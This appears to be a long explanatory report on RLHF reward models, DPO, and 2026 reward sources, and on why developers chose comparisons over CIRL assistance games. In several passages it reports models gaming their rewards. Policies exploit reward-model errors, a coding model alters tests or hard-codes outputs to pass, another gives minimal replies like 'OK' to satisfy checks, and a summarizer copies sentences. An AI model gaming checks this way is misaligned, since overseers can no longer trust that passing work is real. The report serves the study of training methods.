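Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.2. It then predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability σ(1.0) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if she prefers A and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if she prefers B. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss. A surprising judgment changes the model more than an expected one, because the push on the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the reply she rejected, which is 0.269 if she prefers A and 0.731 if she prefers B.

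The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so the developers have to choose a zero point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0.

Each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together, which also saved computation because the model had to evaluate each reply only once.

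### Optimizing a policy against the score

The developers now freeze the reward model and train another copy of the starting model, the policy π, to maximize

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(x′) ]

The first average is over prompts x and the policy's replies y, and the second is over passages x′ from the pretraining text.

- The score r(x, y) rewards replies that the labelers would probably prefer.
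- The logarithm compares the reply's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model π₀. Its average is the KL divergence between the two, so this term penalizes drift. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty and isn't the rationality parameter of the same name.
- The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ is its weight, not a discount factor. Ouyang and colleagues added it because training without it made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Stiennon and colleagues did without it.

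To see what β does, suppose the starting model gives only replies A and B, each with probability 1/2. Without the last term, the best policy gives A with probability σ(1/β), which is 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs and can be badly wrong about others. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) includes samples from a policy trained for positive sentiment without a penalty, and the samples are strings of disconnected words. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

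The usual optimizer is PPO, the method that failed in Minecraft. Its task is easier here because each training episode is a single prompt and reply, scored immediately. Developers can then sample new replies from the improved policy, collect another batch of judgments, and repeat the process.

### How the batch form arose

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training instead of in batches. People compared video clips one or two seconds long while simulated robots and Atari players trained, and the reward model and the policy kept learning at the same time. Using only comparisons from the beginning of training gave poor results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept the same rally going indefinitely. This happened because the policy moved on to behavior that the early comparisons didn't cover. The test used simulated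 judgments, but the cause would be the same with people.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its method as an instance of CIRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The setup fits this description, since only the human knows the reward. But the method doesn't solve for a joint policy, and the agent doesn't choose its actions to learn about the reward. The closest thing it has to a belief is a set of three reward models. The algorithm asked people to compare the clips for which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

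Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models and compared two ways of collecting judgments. In the online version, labelers judged the current policy's outputs throughout training, while in the offline version they judged only the original model's outputs. The two worked equally well for continuing a story in a given style. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model's output over the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. Each figure comes from a single pair of training runs, and the researchers warn that runs varied considerably.

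Online collection was also hard to operate. Sampling, judging, reward fitting and policy training all had to run together, so a bug in one could stop the rest. By the time the labeling company identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's judgments. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting judgments in batches as a compromise. The policy trains against a frozen reward model, and researchers have time to check each batch before using it.

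Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

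Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. The human effort and the computation grew from study to study:

| Study | Human judgments | People and time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | 30 minutes to 5 hours per task | About a day on one GPU per Atari game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 choices among four texts for style, 60,000 for summaries | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | 2 million sampled texts per run |
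| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Thousands of hours | About 320 GPU-days for the larger policy |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors | 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest policy |

With four to nine replies per ranking, 33,000 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. Judgments also took longer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for each, while Stiennon and colleagues' labelers averaged nearly two minutes, if "thousands of hours" means at least 2,000. The labelers had to read a whole post, and first wrote down how they understood each summary on its own.

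Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for reinforcement learning, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Fine-tuning on demonstrations took another 4.9. After this training, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The 1.6% figure leaves out the labelers' pay and applies to a model from 2022, so it isn't a guide to what developers spend today.

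### The savings compared with CIRL

Each step of the batch procedure replaces a harder computation in CIRL, and each replacement relies on an assumption:

| | CIRL | Batch reward modelling | What the saving assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Update a belief over θ after each human action | Keep one fixed score for each output | One score suits everybody who sends the same request |
| Looking ahead | Plan for each reply the human might give | Score a single output | A labeler can see the full value of an output when she reads it |
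| Human model | Work out how she acts in every situation | Apply σ to a difference in scores | Her errors depend only on that difference |
| Learning | Solve a POMDP or search in a simulator | Fit a classifier to judged pairs | The judged outputs resemble what the policy will produce |
| Data | Interpret each action in light of the human's policy at the time | Store judged pairs and use them again | Standards of judgment stay the same |

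Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain request want a short answer and 40% want a long one. If the labelers split the same way, the reward model learns to score the short answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the best policy then gives the short answer 99.97% of the time, if the starting model gave both equally often. A CIRL robot would keep the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and revise them as it learned more about the user. Labelers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. They also hadn't written the prompts themselves, so they could misjudge what the users wanted.

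In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, the human never acts again after sending the prompt, so the policy doesn't have to prepare for every sequence of human actions, as an exact CIRL solver does. The policy still has to choose hundreds of words, but PPO can train it to do this using sampled replies and their scores. The drawback of this setup is that a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it might have led to.

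The Bradley-Terry model of the labeler can be written in one line, unlike the model of a Minecraft player, because the labeler only chooses between two finished outputs and her choice doesn't change either one.

The formula implies that she almost never errs when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues considered this unrealistic and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the worked example, this lowers the probability of preferring A from 0.731 to 0.708, and it keeps the probability from exceeding 0.95 however large the gap is. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that the standard formula can lead to poor inferences because it leaves out systematic biases.

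Ziegler and colleagues ran into such a bias. Their summarization model copied whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. They suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model can't distinguish such a shortcut from a real preference, so the summarization model learned to copy.

Fitting a reward model is ordinary classification, so developers can test it on held-out judgments. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of those of other labelers. A CIRL robot's belief about a real person's reward parameters, θ, can't be checked as directly, because θ is hidden. But the held-out test covers only outputs like those already judged, and the next step, training the policy, moves its outputs away from them.

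In CIRL, the human's policy changes when the robot does, which makes recorded human actions hard to reuse. A judgment that one summary is better than another is easier to reuse because it doesn't depend on which model will later learn from it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their last reward model partly on the 10,790 comparisons they had collected for their first, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues later used the same dataset in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). To check that labelers' standards weren't shifting, Stiennon and colleagues included one type of comparison in most batches, and the labelers' answers to it stayed roughly constant.

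Assistance games can also get part of this last saving if the human model is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues could train many assistants from the same recordings because they assumed that people wouldn't adapt their behavior to each new assistant.

### Where the pipeline is not simple

Fitting the reward model is easier than training the policy with PPO, which involves four networks: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model, and a value network that predicts the final score from an unfinished reply. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, the reward model and the value network the same size. Four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each take up about 107 GB at four bytes per parameter, and training requires extra memory on top of that. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly to save computation and partly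 because training a larger one could be unstable.

Results also depend on settings that developers must find by trial and error. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds for their reward models, because even the order of the data affected the outcome. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could drift from the starting model by quite different amounts, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on a large set of judged dialogues, and couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting that made it better than a base model without such training.

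Mistakes can be hard to notice while a run is in progress. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The policy still wrote fluent text, but training now pushed it toward the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

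The most serious difficulty is over-optimization, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training policies with different penalties against an early reward model and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, the labelers' ratings fell while the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

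One known error was a bias towards longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

These measurements come from models that are small by today's standards, and the exact point at which over-optimization begins will differ for newer ones. But newer models still depend on the quality of the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a reliable reward model as difficult, and says a poor one can greatly affect the policy trained with it.

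### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model altogether. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known result about the penalized objective without the pretraining term. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The earlier example with two replies is a special case. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible reply, so it is far too expensive to compute for real text. The key step is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

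r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) )

With this loss, the developers train the language model directly on stored pairs, without a reward model. They score each reply by how much its probability has changed from the starting model's. To match the gap of 1.0 from the worked pair at β = 0.1, training has to multiply the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Over replies of 100 words, that is a change of only about 10% per word.

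DPO needs two networks instead of four and doesn't generate any text during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO or better. People preferred its summaries to those of a PPO model 58% of the time. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same drift from the starting model, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. Since both methods aim at the same objective, PPO must have fallen well short of the best policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with making training simpler to implement and more stable.

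DPO keeps the one-line human model and the single reply, so it is no closer to CIRL than the pipeline it simplifies. It also depends more on the stored comparisons, because basic DPO learns only from pairs that people have already judged, while a PPO policy is scored on its own new outputs, including replies to prompts that no labeler has seen. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimization appears without a separate reward model, but suspected that a slight decline late in one of their training runs might be an example.

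## Where comparison-based reward models are used in language-model training

Many developers adopted comparison-based reward models after 2022, but the term "RLHF" no longer shows who or what judges a model's outputs. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun uses RLHF as an example of training on tasks whose results can't be verified. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses the term for a method that needs extensive human annotation, and has replaced that method's reward models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the US developer Reflection calls part of its training similar to RLHF, although a language model scores the answers. To find out how far developers adopted human comparisons, we first have to distinguish the possible sources of a reward.

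### Four sources of reward

| Source of reward | What scores each output during training | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human comparisons | A learned scoring function | Many judgments about which output is better |
| Reward model fitted to AI comparisons | A learned scoring function | Instructions for the language model that makes the comparisons |
| Rubric | A language model that checks the output against written criteria | The criteria, or a procedure for generating them |
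| Automatic check | A program | Tasks with known answers or tests |

Developers fit reward models to AI comparisons the same way they fit them to human comparisons. They often call training with AI judgments "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF).

Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with demonstrating that rewards based on such checks improve reasoning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who use these checks still have to decide how much to reward a correct answer, and whether to reward its style or length as well.

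Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single correct answer. *Beyond Score Prediction* defines the reward for reply y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe without meat for four people. The rubric might give a weight of 3 to leaving out meat, 2 to giving quantities for four, and 1 to stating the cooking time. A recipe that meets only the first two criteria earns 5/6, or about 0.83. The judge answers three yes-or-no questions and doesn't have to compare two recipes.

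These sources overlap. Several developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text, often after reasoning about the answer. Such a model can follow a rubric, learn from human comparisons, or do both. StepFun trained one on preference pairs with a loss like an ordinary reward model's, so generative reward models can still use the Bradley-Terry approach.

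### Human comparisons from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI offered instruction-following models before it published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions, which had been trained only on demonstrations. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. The standard automatic metrics of the time therefore covered little of what these customers wanted, while human labelers could compare replies to almost any request.

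OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language Models* (2024). *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) reports that OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT and that Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

Meta gave a detailed account of its comparisons in *Llama 2* (2023). It combined its own data with public datasets:

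| Dataset | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Meta: helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 |
| StackExchange: answers on question-and-answer sites | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI: summaries and answers based on web searches | 189,958 |
| Anthropic: helpfulness and harmlessness | 166,353 |
| Stanford and synthetic data | 108,021 |

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two replies from different versions of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts. It stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, partly because the model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. It collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration.

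Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between outputs from models trained only on demonstrations. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of training to keep its reward models accurate. It also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since a reply that does well on one can do badly on the other.

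Even with this much data, the reward models predicted people's choices only moderately well. On Meta's test sets, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. When annotators had called one reply "significantly better", these figures rose to 80.7% and 94.3%. When they saw almost no difference, both fell to about 55%, close to guessing.

Meta also asked GPT-4 to pick the better reply, without training it for the task. GPT-4 was right 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety, while Meta's specialized models scored about five or six percentage points higher. By 2023, a general language model could therefore be used for some of the same comparisons as a trained reward model, but with lower accuracy.

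Meta kept collecting comparisons for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators sometimes edited the better reply, which produced a ranking of three replies. In each round, Meta fitted a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. It discarded pairs whose replies were too similar.

### Reward signals in 2026

By 2026, several developers were combining rewards from different sources. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes combining rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Because this model isn't an assistant, its training may differ from that of Qwen's chatbots.

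| Report | Automatic checks | Judging by models | Human input or preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify | The model itself, guided by rubrics, for harder-to-verify tasks | A small, diverse set of human annotations |
| *GLM-5* | Rules for requirements that can be stated exactly | Outcome and generative reward models | Expert-written answers as examples of style and quality |
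| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules for logic, code and following instructions | Model verifiers for science and mathematics; rubrics for research reports; a generative reward model for other open-ended tasks | Curated preference pairs |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Programs that check some of the predictions | A judge with a five-part rubric | Rubric criteria adapted to each domain |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Tests and known answers for code, mathematics and science | Rubrics; a generative reward model for helpfulness | New human ratings and comparisons every two weeks |

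DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 pipeline. The model it is training also acts as the judge, replacing reward models that output only a number, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve both the model's answers and its judgments. DeepSeek says this gives better results with very few human annotations. A model that judges its own answers may overlook the errors it tends to make. Training the judge could reduce this risk, but would still require some independent standard of correctness.

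StepFun uses models to check answers even for some tasks with definite answers. In its tests, a model that verified science and mathematics answers led to results 2.0% better on average than a standard program for checking mathematics. For open-ended requests, its generative reward model, itself a language model, compares each answer with a fixed reference answer during training and estimates how likely the answer is to beat the reference.

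Z.ai found that models trained only on model-generated answers tend to become verbose and formulaic. To counteract this weakness of automated feedback, it added answers written by human experts as examples. These examples aren't comparisons, but they give people another way to influence the model's style.

The Qwen team also uses programs that check some predictions to make its judge harder to exploit. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on a rubric of five dimensions, while the programs give a pass or fail. The team combines the two rewards, giving the rubric scores nine times the weight of the program results.

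All five developers have released open-weight models. Their methods may differ from those of developers that keep their leading models closed, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The five also vary in how much they disclose. DeepSeek describes its human annotations as "minimal", whereas Meta published exact counts for Llama 2. Reflection describes the models that judge Beam's outputs only as "internally configured", so outsiders can't tell which model's preferences Beam may have learned.

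### How Beam combines them

Reflection trained two specialist models from the same starting point, one for tasks such as coding and one for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. It then trained Beam to reproduce the behavior of both. The first specialist made over 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks with checkable results.

A model can pass an automatic check without a valid solution, for example by altering the tests or writing code that only returns the expected output. Reflection therefore has a judge examine programming solutions that pass their tests. If the judge finds cheating, the solution receives no credit for correctness. Reflection updated the judge's rubric during training as the model found new ways to cheat.

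Reflection ran into a similar problem when training the model to follow instructions. A program can check whether a reply stays under 50 words, but "OK" would pass without answering the question. When Reflection used only such programs, the model learned to avoid the task itself. A reply now has to pass both the program and a judge that checks whether it addresses the request.

Other instructions come with about 22 criteria on average. Reflection gives a reply a reward of 1 if it meets all the required criteria and 0 otherwise, instead of averaging the scores as in the soup example. This is a much higher standard. A reply with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 22 criteria would have an expected average score of 0.95, but would meet all of them only about 32% of the time. Reflection found that this rule produced more fully successful replies than partial credit did.

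For factual questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A model can therefore expect more reward from answering than from declining only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. These questions make up about 3% of the second specialist's reinforcement learning.

Human comparisons matter most for helpfulness. During training, a generative reward model compares each reply with a stored answer from another model. The comparison covers nine attributes, including correctness, clarity and tone, and produces one of five ratings, from strongly against the reply to strongly in favor. Every two weeks, Reflection calibrates the reward model with new human judgments on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people assess each pair, and Reflection averages the three judgments that agree most.

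At 300 prompts every two weeks, a year would cover 7,800 prompts. Meta collected about 180 times as many comparisons for Llama 2. Reflection's labels are still important because they define what the judge should prefer and reveal when the model has learned to exploit the judge. People first cared most about whether a reply covered the whole request, but as the model improved, they put more weight on whether it stayed focused.

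Reflection's first attempt at this training failed. Scores on its separate evaluation rose early, then collapsed as the model exploited the judge, much as Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse under too much optimization. Reflection solved the problem with a stronger judge, better stored answers and fixes for specific exploits. The evaluation then predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. This close match is encouraging, but it covers only one opponent.

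### How dominant the method was

From 2022 to 2024, human comparisons were central to training InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Anthropic had collected large comparison datasets of its own. It is fair to call comparisons dominant in the final stage of training these assistants, but not in post-training as a whole, since developers also relied on demonstrations.

For the open-weight models of 2026, much of the training in mathematics and programming uses automatic checks, and language models score many open-ended answers. Human comparisons remain important at Reflection, but mainly for calibrating and checking the models that do this scoring. Laidlaw and colleagues described RLHF as part of the dominant approach in 2025, but that description is too broad for the 2026 models if RLHF means fitting a reward model to a large batch of human comparisons.

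This change hasn't brought language-model training much closer to CIRL, because rubrics and automatic checks, like reward models, usually set the standard before the model interacts with its user.

None of the methods in the table solves a CIRL game for both the human's and the assistant's policies. The five reports show that several developers have built capable models without doing this, though they don't rule out that a developer has done it for a released model.

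Reflection's training comes closest to an assistance game in tasks that use software tools. In 59% of these tasks, the model talks to a simulated user, who either follows a script or is played by another language model. Some simulated users reveal important details only when asked. This resembles an assistance POMDP, because the simulated user serves as a fixed human model and the assistant can gather hidden information before it acts. However, the hidden details may be facts, such as an order number, rather than preferences, and Reflection doesn't describe the training as an assistance game.

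As a side effect, the training made the model ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection therefore penalized needless follow-up questions and requests for clarification when the model could have answered directly.

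## Does engineering simplicity explain the adoption?

Developers of language models have trained them against human comparisons, AI judges and automatic checks, while solved CIRL games have stayed in kitchens, grids and Minecraft. The obvious explanation is that comparisons were easier to engineer. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. When developers chose how to train language-model assistants, roughly between 2017 and 2022, comparison-based training was much easier to build than a CIRL assistant.
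2. Nobody could then solve a CIRL game of the size a general assistant would need.
3. Developers choose between training methods largely by how easy they are to build and run.
4. Simplicity therefore explains why developers adopted comparisons and not CIRL.

The first two premises are about the state of the technology, and the people who worked on both methods have commented on them. The third is about motives and has much weaker support.

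### What the participants have said

Paul Christiano, whom TIME calls one of the principal architects of RLHF, was the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. He explained why he worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate a model's actions by their expected consequences, then train the model to take highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to specify human values formally. He expected the simple approach to run into serious problems, and wanted to build it first so that researchers could work on fixes.

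Simplicity was therefore one of his stated motives, but he was choosing the first step of a research program rather than the cheapest way to build a product. He also doesn't say that OpenAI considered and rejected CIRL. The claim that developers preferred comparisons to CIRL because comparisons were simpler is an inference from what each method required.

Comparison-based training didn't look easy at the time. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train a model on expensive human evaluations. Applying the method to language models required substantial new infrastructure and took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. So developers did not pick up a method that was ready to use, though this is consistent with the first premise, that CIRL was harder.

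Researchers who worked on assistance games agree that the games were harder. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Overcooked* study, called them "extremely intractable to solve" and said that deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn preferences and coordination at the same time. He said people working on CIRL usually dropped the second player and studied preference learning alone, for example from comparisons. On his account, comparison-based training is partly what remained of CIRL after researchers removed the hardest part.

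Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games were "largely dismissed in complex settings" because of two obstacles. An assistant has to make decisions while uncertain about the reward, which researchers considered computationally intractable. It also needs an accurate model of how people respond to it, which RLHF doesn't require. Laidlaw's co-authors Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan also co-wrote the 2016 paper on CIRL, so they know the field's history well. But they had a reason to stress the obstacles, since the new paper claims to overcome them.

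Hadfield-Menell's testimony is more mixed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that building the ideas behind assistance games into near-term systems was easy and would bring benefits. But he thought the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. The second premise therefore holds for general assistants but not for every useful application. The dates also support that premise. In 2018, Malik and colleagues tested their solvers on people in two-step games, and the Minecraft assistant appeared in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT.

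If the second premise is true, the argument hardly depends on the third. Developers can't adopt a method that nobody knows how to carry out, whether or not they like simple methods. "Simplicity" then means just that only one of the two methods was available. The third premise matters for the stronger claim that developers would have passed over CIRL even if a workable but laborious version had existed.

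### Developers passed over a simpler method

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is simpler than RLHF. It needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and developers already used the same procedure to train language models on text. OpenAI and Meta collected demonstrations but then added RLHF as well, which suggests they did not choose mainly by ease.

Researchers had evidence that reinforcement learning was worth the trouble. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization tests, labelers preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning to a supervised one for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. The team also checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for statements that the source didn't support. The reinforcement-learning model's summaries were accurate for 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model.

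However, the model achieved this accuracy mostly by copying sentences. Labelers preferred an even simpler program, which copied the first three sentences of the source, over the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that their labelers were rewarding the wrong thing, and planned to improve how they collected judgments. A preference for easy methods can't explain why they continued with a method that they expected to work only later.

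In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already given reasons not to rely on imitation. Demonstrations have to come from experts at the task, but non-experts can often give feedback. Even a perfect imitator is only as good as the people it imitates. Leike and colleagues thought imitation might be a useful first step but was unlikely to stay competitive.

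The best evidence on the other side comes from Christiano himself, who wrote in 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues. Others disagreed in the discussion of his post. One argued that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot avoids saying.

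Participants looked for evidence in two OpenAI models. By their account, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, including on the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by PPO against a reward model. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. But the two may have differed in their training data, and OpenAI had already used human ratings to select examples for the first. So the comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning added, or how well demonstrations alone would have worked.

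Christiano also wrote that if people hadn't adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that "hackier alternatives" worked just as well. This suggests that the third premise would be more accurate if it said that developers choose the easiest method among those that give clearly better results. The revised premise is no longer enough to rule out CIRL, because a CIRL assistant, though laborious, might have given better results, and nobody has tested that for language models.

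### Three kinds of simplicity

"Simplicity" can mean at least three things here: low compute requirements, a good fit with existing training code, and no need for a detailed model of the user.

Computing cost is the weakest candidate explanation. Developers were willing to spend more on reinforcement learning once it produced results. It was a small expense for InstructGPT, but by 2026 Reflection was running over 100 million training attempts for one part of Beam. A university laboratory could afford to build the Minecraft assistant. Large CIRL games can't be solved exactly on any budget, but developers rarely need exact solutions.

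Reward modelling did fit existing code. Developers could build reward models from the language models they already had, and PPO was already available. Leike and colleagues listed another advantage: developers can swap in a better reinforcement-learning agent whenever one appears, because reward modelling separates the goal from the behavior. Ziegler and colleagues released code for the version in which people judge outputs only before training, which gave other groups a working example, though only for a small model.

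The same code can run an assistance game once the human's policy is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant this way in Minecraft, using PPO. The code wasn't the obstacle, since the program ran as intended, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

CIRL also fits poorly with deep learning at a more basic level. A developer chooses data and a loss, and training finds a network that does well on them. CIRL requires the finished assistant to internally hold a belief about the user's goal and revise it. Many networks can give the same answers on the training examples, but only some of them reason this way. AssistanceZero partly avoids this problem by learning to predict the goal, but it trains on the true goals, which nobody has recorded for the requests people send to a chatbot.

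This leaves the model of the user. Comparison-based training assumes only that a labeler tends to choose the reply with the higher score, but a CIRL assistant needs a model of what a person with each possible goal would say or do in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues had to do considerable work to model even Minecraft players, who could only move, place blocks and break them.

Even the one-line model of a labeler can lead RLHF to go against what most people prefer. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) simulated a population in which 60% prefer concise messages and 40% prefer verbose ones. Standard RLHF learned to write concisely, as the majority wanted, when people chose between two messages, but verbosely when they chose from longer lists.

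For example, when people choose from two concise messages and one verbose one, the 60% who prefer concise messages split their votes evenly, so each concise message gets 30% and the verbose one gets 40%. The standard formula assumes that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen doesn't depend on what else is on the list, so it gives the verbose message the highest score. Xu and colleagues observe that the flaw is much less visible when people compare only two options. Developers could therefore ignore their labelers' psychology partly because they happened to ask for pairwise comparisons.

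### If any CIRL game could be solved for free

To separate the difficulty of solving a game from the difficulty of specifying it, suppose that in 2019 a developer had a program that instantly returned an optimal policy pair for any CIRL game, and wanted to use it to build a general chatbot. Some parts of the game would be easy to specify. The state is the conversation so far, each action is a message, and the transition rule adds the message to the conversation.

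The set of possible goals, Θ, is much harder to specify. In Minecraft a goal is a finished house, which a grid of blocks describes completely. No such format exists for what someone wants from advice about a job offer. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that many failures come from features missing from the system's description of what people value. His example was Facebook, which can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that evidence can correct a poor prior but can't add a goal that was left out of the set.

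The developer also needs a reward function that scores every conversation for every goal. The practical way to get one would be to ask people which of two conversations serves a stated goal better, and fit a function to their answers. That function is a reward model with the goal as an extra input, so a ready-made solver wouldn't remove the need for comparisons.

CIRL also needs a prior over goals, and Leike and colleagues stress that the performance of any CIRL algorithm depends on the quality of this prior. Hadfield-Menell suggested fitting it to data if the product has many users, but said that much of the work on assistance games lacked a rigorous account of where priors come from.

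Finally, the solver would return a policy for the human that no human would follow. If typing takes any effort, an optimal user would type a three-letter code instead of "suggest a soup without meat for four people". Each of the 17,576 possible codes could stand for a different goal, but as in the slot-machine example, they work only if both sides agree on what each code means. Hadfield-Menell described codes like these as highly informative but brittle.

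To rule out such codes, the developer must require the human in the game to write as real people do, which takes a model of how people with different goals phrase requests, react to answers and correct mistakes. The solver's answer will then be only as good as that model.

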